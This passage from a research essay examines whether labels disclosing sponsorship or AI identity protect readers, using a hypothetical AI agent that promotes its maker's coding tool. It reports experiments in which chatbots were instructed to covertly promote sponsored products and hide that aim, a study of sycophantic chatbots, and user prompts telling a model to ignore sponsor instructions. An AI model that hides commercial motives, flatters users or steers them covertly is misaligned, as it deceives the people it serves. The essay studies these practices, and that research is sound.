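| Logo | 10.5% |

Overall, 9% of readers recognized the advertisement as advertising. Clearer wording and greater prominence both increased recognition, but the evidence that the logo helped was weaker. Even with the clearest wording, 88% of readers did not recognize it.

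To pass the test, participants had to say that the page contained advertising, then explain in their own words where they had seen it and why they thought it was advertising. Someone who took "advertising" to mean only banners could have failed despite knowing that the bank had paid for the article. The share who knew was therefore probably higher than 9%, but it would have to be many times higher before the uninformed readers were no longer a "significant minority" under the FTC's standard.

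Participants who recognized the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. They also viewed advertising in general less favorably, but journalism more favorably. Recognition may not have caused these differences, because only about 66 people recognized the advertisement, and they tended to be younger and better educated than the rest. If recognition does lower a publisher's credibility, publishers have a reason to keep labels weak. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that some publishers weakened their labels after advertisers complained that the labels made sponsored material too recognizable.

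Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* and concluded that few people notice disclosures, but that those who do are more likely to use what they know about persuasion. In the experiment in *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020), an explicit label did not always alert readers. It had more effect on people who had read a warning about such advertising beforehand and on people who already knew more about how the media work.

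### Labels matter most when the speaker looks independent

Ada's writing is closer to a social media post than to a newspaper article. In *This Post Is Sponsored*, Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017) showed 409 people in the Netherlands a Facebook feed containing a picture of the footballer David Beckham drinking Illy coffee. Some participants saw the post from Beckham's account, and others saw it from Illy's. Half of the versions had Facebook's "Sponsored" label under the account name.

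Of the 225 people who saw a version with the label, 133 (59%) did not remember the label when researchers showed it to them afterwards. Fifteen people who had not seen a label said they had.

Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the post was advertising, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without a label, Illy's post averaged 6.07 and Beckham's averaged 4.98. Among people who noticed the label, Beckham's average rose to 6.07, while Illy's barely changed, at 6.13. The label helped people recognize advertising only when the speaker might have had another reason to post, since they already knew why a coffee company would post a picture of its coffee.

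This result supports the legal distinction between Ada's praise under Brindle's logo, which resembles Illy's post, and the same praise on Ada's own account, which resembles Beckham's.

People who recognized Beckham's post as advertising distrusted it more and were less willing to like, share or comment on it. A label that makes people recognize advertising can therefore reduce the reach a company is paying for.

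The comparison above leaves out everyone who missed the label, which makes labelling look more effective than it was. Including them gives an average of about 5.65 for the labelled posts and 5.52 for the unlabelled ones. That difference of about 0.13 points better reflects the effect of a small "Sponsored" label on a whole audience. People who noticed the label may also have differed from those who didn't. The researchers tested for this bias and found none, but that test cannot replace random assignment.

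### How large are the effects?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers, which drew on 57 datasets. It expressed each effect as a correlation between seeing a disclosure and a particular response, where 0 means the disclosure made no difference and 1 or −1 would mean it determined the response completely.

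If half of readers see a label and scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.255 means that about 60% of readers who see the label score above the overall average for recognizing the advertisement, compared with 40% of those who don't. The table converts the correlations for the other responses in the same way.

| Response | Correlation | Above average with a label | Above average without one |
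|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the message as advertising | 0.255 | 60% | 40% |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.257 | 60% | 40% |
| Finding the message or its source credible | −0.132 | 45% | 55% |
| Liking the brand | −0.108 | 46% | 54% |
| Intending to buy or otherwise favor the brand | −0.023 | 49% | 51% |

Sponsorship labels have a moderate effect on recognition and small effects on credibility and liking. Their effect on intentions is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These are averages over very different experiments, and Eisend and colleagues adjusted them for measurement error, which makes them somewhat larger than the raw differences.

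These figures give little support to companies that refuse to label their posts for fear of losing sales, or to consumer advocates who expect labels to stop people buying. A company could also use the result for intentions to argue that a hidden tie was not material, but the Endorsement Guides also count effects on credibility, which disclosure lowers on average. Most of the experiments measured stated intentions after a single exposure, which may not predict what people eventually buy.

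The average effects are small, and even people who notice the label do not seem to react strongly against the brand. In samples where everyone was aware of the disclosure, Eisend and colleagues found clearly better recognition (a correlation of 0.396, compared with 0.209 in other samples), but opinions of the brand were not significantly worse.

The researchers also examined why disclosure lowers people's opinion of a brand. In their analysis, merely recognizing a message as advertising made people more likely to remember the brand but didn't change how much they liked it. Understanding that the message was trying to persuade them made them more resistant, less inclined to believe it and less fond of the brand. The analysis combines correlations from different experiments, so it cannot prove that one reaction caused the next. It does suggest a weakness in "#ad", which identifies the kind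 of message but leaves readers to work out the motive. A label such as "Brindle, which sells this tool" tells them the motive.

Disclosures that contained the word "advertising" correlated with recognition at 0.418, about twice the correlation for other disclosures. They also did not measurably reduce credibility, although only six results support that finding. Disclosures that named the brand made people more likely to remember it, so a sponsor label can itself be a mild form of advertising.

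Timing had the largest effect on trust. When the disclosure came after the message, its correlation with credibility was −0.423, compared with −0.014 for disclosures that came earlier. One likely explanation is that people feel tricked when they learn about a sponsor after reading. Putting the disclosure in a footer on Ada's essays could therefore be the worst choice for both Brindle and readers, because readers who reached it might trust Ada less than if the essay had opened with the same words.

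The averages don't hold for every age group or period. Disclosures hardly helped children and adolescents recognize advertising, with a correlation of 0.019 compared with 0.300 for adults. Disclosures also harmed brands less in later experiments, while their effect on recognition stayed about the same. Honest labels may therefore harm companies less now than they did when the research began.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

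All of these experiments kept the message the same and changed only the label. In real life, people who have to make a disclosure can also change their message. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested what happens when they can.

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, some assigned to be advisers and the others estimators. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a written suggestion.

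Cain's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* reports an experiment in which people estimated the value of jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, with help from advisers. Estimators earned more when their estimates were accurate. In one group, advisers did too, and the estimators knew this. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Estimators in only one of those groups learned of this conflict of interest, from a note in large bold type under the advice.

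| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest gave higher suggestions, and they gave still higher ones when they knew that the estimators would learn of the conflict. Estimators discounted the advice more when the conflict was disclosed, as the average gap between suggestion and guess grew from $5.17 to $7.64. But this increase of about $2.50 did not offset the $4 rise in the suggestions. With disclosure, the estimators made larger errors and earned less, while the advisers earned more, though the differences in earnings fell just short of the usual threshold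 for statistical significance.

One flaw in the design was that inflated suggestions sometimes brought guesses closer to the truth, because most people underestimate how much money is in a jar. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, which was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Participants had far more information about a house than about a jar, and each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to write a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. Estimators again earned less when the conflict was disclosed (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

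In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more when they must disclose a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect the audience to discount what they say (strategic exaggeration), or they may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned (moral licensing). The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed, because a smaller group of advisers became more restrained when they had to disclose. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger, because participants judged biased advice to be less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

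People may also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warning made no significant difference, and students' answers still shifted towards the suggestions.

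In other experiments, disclosure made people more likely to follow advice, even though they trusted it less. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a choice between two die rolls for prizes. One roll was worth more than twice as much on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers would get a prize roll of their own only if the other person chose the worse option. When these advisers recommended the worse option, 52% of people complied if the adviser didn't disclose the conflict, and 81% complied if the adviser did. People said that refusing would have felt uncomfortable, partly because it would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. Compliance fell when the disclosure came from somebody else, when people decided in private, or when they had time to think.

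This pressure is probably weak for someone reading Ada's posts alone, because nobody is watching and Ada gets no signal when a reader ignores its advice. It could be stronger in a long private conversation. The other mechanisms are more likely to apply to AI agents, although no experiment described here tested them on one. For example, Brindle's staff might write a more aggressive system prompt for Ada because they think the label has given readers fair warning.

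### When a confession builds trust

Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 2006 trial involving physicians as evidence that disclosure may increase trust in an adviser, either because it seems honest or because people take payment from a company as a sign of professional standing. They also cite a survey in which more than 90% of patients expressed little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. In a separate scenario, however, people who imagined being patients trusted a doctor less after learning that the doctor would profit from the recommended treatment.

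Some readers might therefore find "I'm an AI agent run by Brindle" candid. That would be fine if Ada's comparison of coding tools were sound, but if it were biased, the label would make bad advice more credible, and a regulator who checked only for a label would see nothing wrong.

The researchers mainly suggest removing the conflict where possible. When Carnegie Mellon University announced later work by Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein, it noted that virtually all the earlier experiments had tested conflicts that advisers could not avoid. A doctor can refuse a drug company's gifts, and having to disclose them might be a reason to do so. Brindle cannot stop being Ada's maker, so the earlier, more discouraging experiments are the better guide to Ada's case.

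Comparing advice from different sources can help when a conflict of interest is unavoidable. In their 2011 paper, Cain and colleagues found that people gave biased advice less weight when they also received advice from someone without a conflict. This worked only when people saw both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had a conflict, and received biased advice that was visibly biased. Brindle could apply this by linking to an independent test in the same post as Ada's recommendation, ideally a test that Brindle's tool did not win.

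Other researchers have found that disclosure may work better with penalties for biased advisers or many rounds of feedback. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that either is practical in most real situations, where bias is hard to identify. Coding tools may be an exception, since a programmer can find out within minutes whether a bug is gone.

### How many influencers use a label at all?

Every experiment so far assumes that the advertiser adds the label, but advertisers often don't. The European Commission and national consumer authorities checked the posts of 576 influencers for a survey published in February 2024. Of these, 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it as advertising. About 40% promoted their own products or brands, the closest human parallel to Ada's situation, and most of those did not disclose consistently.

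Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler estimated that 96% of sponsored influencer posts on Twitter had no disclosure. They analyzed more than 100 million posts but had to infer which ones were sponsored, so the estimate depends on how they detected them. It also counts posts, whereas the European figure counts people.

Low compliance adds to the problem of unnoticed labels. If companies labelled 20% of their paid posts and readers noticed 41% of the labels, as in the Beckham experiment, readers would notice a label on about 8% of the paid posts they saw.

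When companies label only some of their paid posts, a missing label is hard to interpret. Suppose someone reads 1,000 posts praising products, and companies paid for 300 of them but labelled only 60. Of the 940 unlabelled posts, 240 are still paid, or about one in four. A reader who has learned to look for labels might trust those 240 more than if labels did not exist.

NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports that in a sting shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections, 35% of the TikTok influencers approached agreed to promote candidates without disclosing the payment. Agreeing doesn't mean they would have published the posts, but the figure suggests that many missing labels are deliberate.

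### The 2026 campaigns for the AI industry

On November 16, 2026, Model Republic published Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation into promotion for AI companies and their political allies. Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to share articles over more than a year. Model Republic is linked to The Midas Project, a group critical of the large AI companies.

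Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI that appeared to come from Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. Most of the articles they promoted either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's position on China and AI chips, including sales by the chipmaker Nvidia. Only three took a cautious view of AI. Most of the posts had no label. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group that does not reveal its donors and has connections to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

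Dowdell had no payment records, so he worked from the links in the posts. The links typically passed through mycreator.studio before reaching the article. The mycreator.studio address contained a code for the influencer and the campaign, which would allow someone to count each influencer's clicks. Many of the links then added a tag to the article's address that listed "urban_legend" as the visitor's source. None of the links listed another source without also listing Urban Legend.

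Older evidence connected the same system to the firm. Wired had reported in 2022 that Urban Legend used a particular link-shortening address and paid influencers for clicks or other actions. Links from that address passed through mycreator.studio in 2021, and one influencer who had used them confirmed to Wired that they had had a contract with the firm. In an archived copy of the firm's software from December 2023, Dowdell also found terms under which influencers "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or similar actions that the firm could track. One influencer who had shared more than 100 of the links posted an invitation to join Urban Legend as a "paid influencer". The firm declined to comment.

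There is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence of payment for any single post, because an influencer whose link produced no clicks may have earned nothing. A reader would still want to know about the arrangement, and under the Endorsement Guides the chance of payment can be a material connection even if no money arrives. Model Republic calls the payments likely. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) also reports them as allegations, whereas the headline of *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) states them as fact. Udinmwen put the influencers' combined reach at 14 million followers, but that figure doesn't show how many people saw the posts.

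The links don't show who hired Urban Legend. Several campaigns favored Nvidia, but Nvidia could have benefited without paying for them.

Some of the articles may also have been paid for. Trending Politics, a news site, had filed four of its five promoted pieces as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Readers who reached the site could in principle find the label, but people who saw only an influencer's unlabelled post recommending the article would not have seen it. Many of these posts argued for a government policy rather than a product, so the FTC might have no power over them even if every payment were proven.

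Dowdell could trace these campaigns because an outside firm had to measure each influencer's clicks to pay for them. An agent that posts for its own developer needs no contract and earns no fee. If Brindle had Ada publish unlabeled essays against an AI law, there might be no tracking link for an investigator to follow.

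## How do people weigh persuasion from a machine persona?

The experiments on sponsorship labels tested messages from companies and people. Other studies have tested machine speakers in sales calls, political messages, social media posts and shopping advice. Most varied either the disclosure that the speaker was a machine or the disclosure of its sponsor, but Ada's readers may need both.

### Sales calls from a chatbot

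An early field experiment suggested that telling customers they are talking to a machine could ruin a sales pitch. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

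Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed.

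The loss in sales was smaller when the chatbot disclosed its identity later, or when the customer already had experience with AI. Late disclosure helps the seller but does less for the customer, because the customer has already heard the pitch. It would also come too late under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act. Disclosing a sponsor late seems to damage trust more, since Eisend and colleagues found that credibility suffered most when the disclosure followed the message. A company that waits until the end to disclose both the chatbot and the sponsor might therefore make the sale at the expense of the customer's trust.

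### Arguments with an AI label

In one study, labeling political arguments as AI-generated had almost no effect on how persuasive they were. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. According to the preprint, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages in 2024 and the researchers corrected factual errors. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another was told that a policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author.

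On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, which is well within chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the message's effect. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they had not overlooked it.

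The label may have helped the AI by describing it as an expert model "trained in U.S. policy", a credential Ada's label would not carry. Participants also came from an online research panel whose members are relatively familiar with AI-generated text. Older people responded about 3 points less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested AI labels in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent AI label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would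 argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. Among people who had read the instructions, it rose by only 6.3 points. They also found the conversation more manipulative, mentally argued back more and favored stronger penalties for the campaign.

The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, including the unlabelled one, 98% to 99% of people knew that they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group even remembered seeing a label.

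An opening sentence that names Brindle as well as the AI would be closer to the fuller disclosure, but it may have a weaker effect. The researchers can't tell which part of their disclosure changed people's responses, and the order to hide the aim may have alarmed people more than the aim itself. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas someone who dislikes Ada's disclosure can scroll past.

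### Why did the phone customers react so differently?

The customers in the 2019 experiment probably assumed that a caller was human, so the disclosure corrected a mistake that people typing into a chat window had not made. Readers of an unlabelled text fall between these groups. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of those who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Ada's readers on a social network would probably be divided too, especially as the account has a human name.

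The tasks also differed. Buying a financial product costs money and requires the customer to rely on the caller's competence and goodwill, whereas someone taking a survey can agree with a policy for free and judge the argument without trusting its author. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images did lower belief in the claims the images implied, by about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. People treat a picture as evidence that something happened, and it becomes weaker evidence once they learn that software made it.

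Ada's claim "I have tried every coding tool" is more like the picture than the policy argument, because readers can't check it. An AI label might therefore reduce Ada's persuasiveness more than the political experiments suggest. If Ada explained why a particular line of code fails and how to fix it, programmers could check the explanation themselves, and the label would probably matter less.

People have presumably become more familiar with AI since 2019, and even then customers with AI experience reacted less strongly. But no experiment varied the product, medium, timing and audience's experience together, so nobody knows how much of the difference each explains.

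A label can also make people think less of a speaker without making the speaker less influential. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers tested warnings about a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A basic AI label did not significantly change people's perceptions. An explicit warning about the flattery made the chatbot seem slightly less trustworthy and objective, but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. A regulator who only asked readers whether they trusted a labelled post could therefore overestimate how well the label protects them.

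Where people see the label may matter too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes research finding that people penalize AI writing when they believe the surrounding content mixes human and machine work. That is true of a social media feed but not of a chat window, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their results don't show whether AI labels are useful in feeds.

### Virtual influencers

Virtual influencers are closer to Ada than an unnamed chatbot is, because followers get to know a character with a name and a personality. In *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers*, Chu, Looi and Liu (2026) combined 46 experiments. People had less favorable attitudes toward virtual influencers and their messages than toward human ones, but their intentions and behavior were about the same for both.

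The virtual influencers were at a disadvantage when they had few followers or their follower count was not shown, but the disadvantage was negligible for those with large followings. A new agent would therefore probably be at a greater disadvantage than an established one.

*How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* (2026) combined results from 76 studies with 64,545 participants. Human-likeness was associated with a greater intention to buy, partly because people found more human-like characters more credible. The number of followers made no significant difference to these relationships. Chu and colleagues compared virtual influencers with human ones, while this larger analysis looked at what makes virtual influencers effective, so the findings do not necessarily conflict.

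Disclosing that a persona is AI can undo some of the benefit of looking human. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers in which disclosure reduced link clicks and three-second video plays, particularly for highly realistic characters. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the disclosure went against people's expectations and caused negative feelings. Among people who had already interacted with virtual influencers, however, highly realistic characters with a disclosure got more engagement than less human-like ones.

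The prominence of the label also matters. *Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025) reports two experiments, with 245 and 429 young American women who used Instagram. Participants found virtual influencers with a prominent label less credible than either human influencers or virtual ones with a subtle label. Lower credibility was associated with a worse opinion of the brand and less intention to buy. Companies, like publishers, therefore have a reason to keep labels subtle.

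The second of those experiments also compared digital and non-digital products, and the type of product made no significant difference to the effects of the label, even though it seems reasonable to expect people to accept a machine's opinion of software more readily than its opinion of face cream. The National Advertising Division objected that software cannot experience a supplement's benefits. That objection legally separates Ada from the AI wellness influencers, but readers may not make the same distinction.

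Sponsor labels on these characters have received less attention. The experiments in *Novelty vs. trust in virtual influencers* found that human-like characters produced more engagement and a greater intention to buy than anime-like ones because people trusted them more. This advantage existed only when the researchers did not disclose the sponsorship. People may trust a character more because it looks human, but withdraw that trust once they know it is sponsored.

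The Advertising Research Foundation's *When Virtual Influencers Disclose Sponsorships* (2025) summarizes an analysis of more than 48,000 comments on Lil Miquela's Instagram posts. Comments were more positive on posts that disclosed a sponsorship, but this is weak evidence that the disclosures pleased people, because the sponsored posts may have differed in other ways and most readers never comment. In an accompanying experiment, people felt more personally connected to the character when posts had no sponsor. Many commenters were confused about whether Lil Miquela was human, although the account had announced in 2018 that she was a robot. A single announcement from Brindle that Ada is software would probably not be enough, even for people who follow the account.

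### Sponsored answers from chatbots

A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's product combines a machine speaker with a commercial motive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well such chatbots persuade people, using 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Participants picked one book from a catalog of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others asked a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

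The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they could tell which books the system had promoted. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table gives the average score.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
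| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving the sponsored books from a search page into a chat made no significant difference, but instructing the chatbots to persuade did. The five models were about equally effective. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but the techniques most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A "Sponsored" label does not help a reader notice this treatment of the other books. If Ada wrote three enthusiastic paragraphs about Brindle's tool and one dull sentence about each rival, the dull sentences would still look like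 neutral reporting even if the praise were labeled.

The label and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval based on the published standard errors runs from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase, so the label may have helped somewhat. The comparison is imperfect because the labelled version ran about three weeks after the unlabelled one. Even with a 12-point reduction, people would still have chosen sponsored books far more often than they did on the search page.

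Afterwards, the researchers offered participants a dollar instead of their book, then revealed the sponsorship and offered the choice again. In all three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. The drop was the same among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests they had not fully connected the word "Sponsored" with how the chatbot had talked to them.

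In an earlier experiment, Tang, Sun and colleagues (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024) gave 179 people a chatbot that either contained no advertising, worked products into its answers without a label, or did so with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the screen. About half of the people with the link did not notice it. Answers from GPT-4o, the newer of the two models, scored higher for credibility and helpfulness when they contained unlabelled advertising than when they contained none. One participant mistook product links for references and thought the chatbot was drawing on credible sources.

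The advertising could also end up in the user's own writing. One participant asked for help with a cover letter and got a passage about making classroom materials with Canva, a design program. More people asked the chatbot to stop advertising than clicked the link. A disclosure might therefore work better if the agent could also give it in conversation, so that Ada would name Brindle when asked "Who pays you?"

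Part of the difficulty is technical, because a search page has separate places for advertisements and a chatbot's answer is continuous text. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of steering that Camargo describes to work a sponsor's name into the answer as the model writes it. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that the model finish an answer without advertising and a separate system then insert prewritten advertisements between its paragraphs. A company can clearly label those advertisements, but it can't easily label a recommendation that Ada's model was always slightly more likely to make.

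### What happens when the user asks for a table?

Users can sometimes protect themselves better than a label protects them. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a travel chatbot's system prompt mentions a sponsorship agreement with some airlines. When a user wants to fly to Mumbai, the chatbot can recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The replication covered ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers then added short requests to the user's message.

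| Request added to the user's message | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

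The table may have helped less than the paper's title suggests. The successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight always cost about twice as much. A request with the price rule but no table worked nearly as well. The experiment does not show whether a table would help someone choosing between similarly priced coding tools, who has no simple rule to give the model.

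The researchers had other models grade the replies, and the result held regardless of the grader. Without any added request, the share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 47% to 71% across graders. With the table request, it stayed below 2% for the open models under every grader.

These measurements are of models, not people, and the method works only for someone who thinks to make the request. A reader who sees Ada's post in a feed isn't in a conversation and can't make it. Brindle could do the equivalent by publishing a table of results for all six tools beneath Ada's verdict, including the tasks on which its own tool did badly.

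### Neutral instrument or familiar character?

Two explanations from psychology bear on how readers might take a machine's praise for its maker. The first is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is impartial and precise because it has no feelings or ambitions. *When AI admits its flaws* treats an "AI-generated" label on an advertisement as an automatic trigger for this shortcut. The second is called Computers Are Social Actors. According to *From anthropomorphism to prosocial intention*, even minimal social cues can lead people to treat software much as they treat other people. They can do this even when they know it is software.

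Some chatbot users seem to assume neutrality. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, several people noticed brand names and thought the chatbot had mentioned those brands because they were popular and trustworthy. One compared chatbots to a library or school. In a survey of 48 people by Xu and colleagues, a respondent worried that "due to our trust in AI" people often fail to notice hidden advertisements.

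People don't seem to give machines extra credit simply for being machines. The sales chatbot lost most of its sales when it disclosed that it was a chatbot, and prominent labels made virtual influencers less credible. In the book experiment, a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first had no significant advantage over a search page.

The social explanation better fits the evidence on virtual influencers, since the more human-like characters did better. The social explanation also fits the sales calls, where customers faulted the chatbot for lacking knowledge and empathy, the qualities they would want in a human salesperson. The political experiments favor neither explanation. People may simply have found the arguments convincing, regardless of who or what wrote them.

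If readers think software is neutral, Ada's statement "I'm an AI agent" should make a report of test results more believable, because a program does not earn commission. Naming Brindle could then destroy that trust, since readers would learn that the program has an owner with something to sell. But the trust could survive if readers thought a program would report the same numbers whoever owned it. A sponsor label would then protect readers less when the speaker was a machine than when it was a person.

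If readers treat Ada as a character, they should discount its praise roughly as they would an employee's, whether or not they know it is software. Calling Ada an AI might still reduce trust somewhat, as it did for the realistic virtual influencers, but naming Brindle would have about the same effect with or without that label. When Claude thanks Anthropic for an "extraordinary" opportunity, people who see Claude as a character may take this as a satisfied employee's opinion, while people who see it as an instrument may not treat it as evidence about the company.

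Both explanations could be right, but for different statements. People may trust a test result because they expect machines to be precise, and a remark about being well treated because the character seems sincere. The FTC makes nearly the same distinction between an endorser's findings and the endorser's opinions or experience, though it did not have machines in mind.

### An experiment with four versions of one post

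None of these experiments tests a machine that praises its own maker. The political chatbot spoke for a campaign, the shopping chatbots promoted randomly chosen books, and research on virtual influencers mostly concerns characters who promote other companies' products. Researchers do recognize that ownership matters. *Authenticity across human and synthetic influencers* (Lin, Fikry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,676 articles and found that research on synthetic influencers puts more weight on identity disclosure, ownership and accountability than research on human influencers does.

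A direct test would show everyone the same post under the name Ada: "I ran six coding tools on 50 tasks, and Patchwell completed the most." Only the line above it would change, telling readers that Ada was a machine, that Brindle was behind the account, both or neither. The table uses invented average ratings of the post's credibility, from 0 to 100, to show what each explanation might predict.

| Line above the post | Readers think machines are neutral until they know the owner | Readers think machines are neutral whoever owns them | Readers treat Ada as a character |
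|---|---|---|---|
| "New post from this account." | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| "This account belongs to an AI agent." | 55 | 55 | 46 |
| "This account belongs to Brindle, which sells Patchwell." | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| "This account belongs to an AI agent run by Brindle, which sells Patchwell." | 42 | 52 | 38 |

When readers don't know that Ada is software, naming Brindle lowers the rating by 8 points in all three columns. When they do know, it lowers the rating by 13 points in the first column, 3 in the second and 8 in the third. An experiment that tested only one of these disclosures could not tell the three possibilities apart.

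Comparing two differences requires a large sample. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each of the four versions has 784 readers, the standard error of the comparison is the square root of 4 × 25² / 784, or about 1.8 points. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap between the differences. The experiment would need about 3,100 people, roughly twice as many as Gallegos and colleagues recruited.

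The post should appear in a realistic feed among posts by people, since the penalty for AI writing seems to depend on readers seeing the two together. Afterwards, participants should say who they think wrote the post and who runs the account. The main analysis should include all participants, even though many who see an unlabelled version will guess that Ada is an AI and many who see a labelled one will miss the label.

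Ratings alone would not show whether the labels helped anyone, so participants could also choose one of the six tools to repair a broken program, with a bonus if it worked. Ada's claim that Patchwell is the best tool would be true for half of them and false for the other half. A good disclosure would make people less likely to follow the false recommendation without putting them off the true one. If people became equally less likely to follow either one, they would have learned to distrust Ada but not to tell when its advice was sound.

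The researchers could run the same four versions with a second post, in which Ada thanks Brindle for treating it well and doesn't mention a product. They would also have to tell participants afterwards what they had concealed, as Salvi and colleagues did. A single post cannot show how someone would respond after following Ada for months, reading its jokes and taking its advice on other bugs. That reader may have seen the disclosure so often that they no longer notice it, or may know Brindle's interest so well that the label adds nothing.
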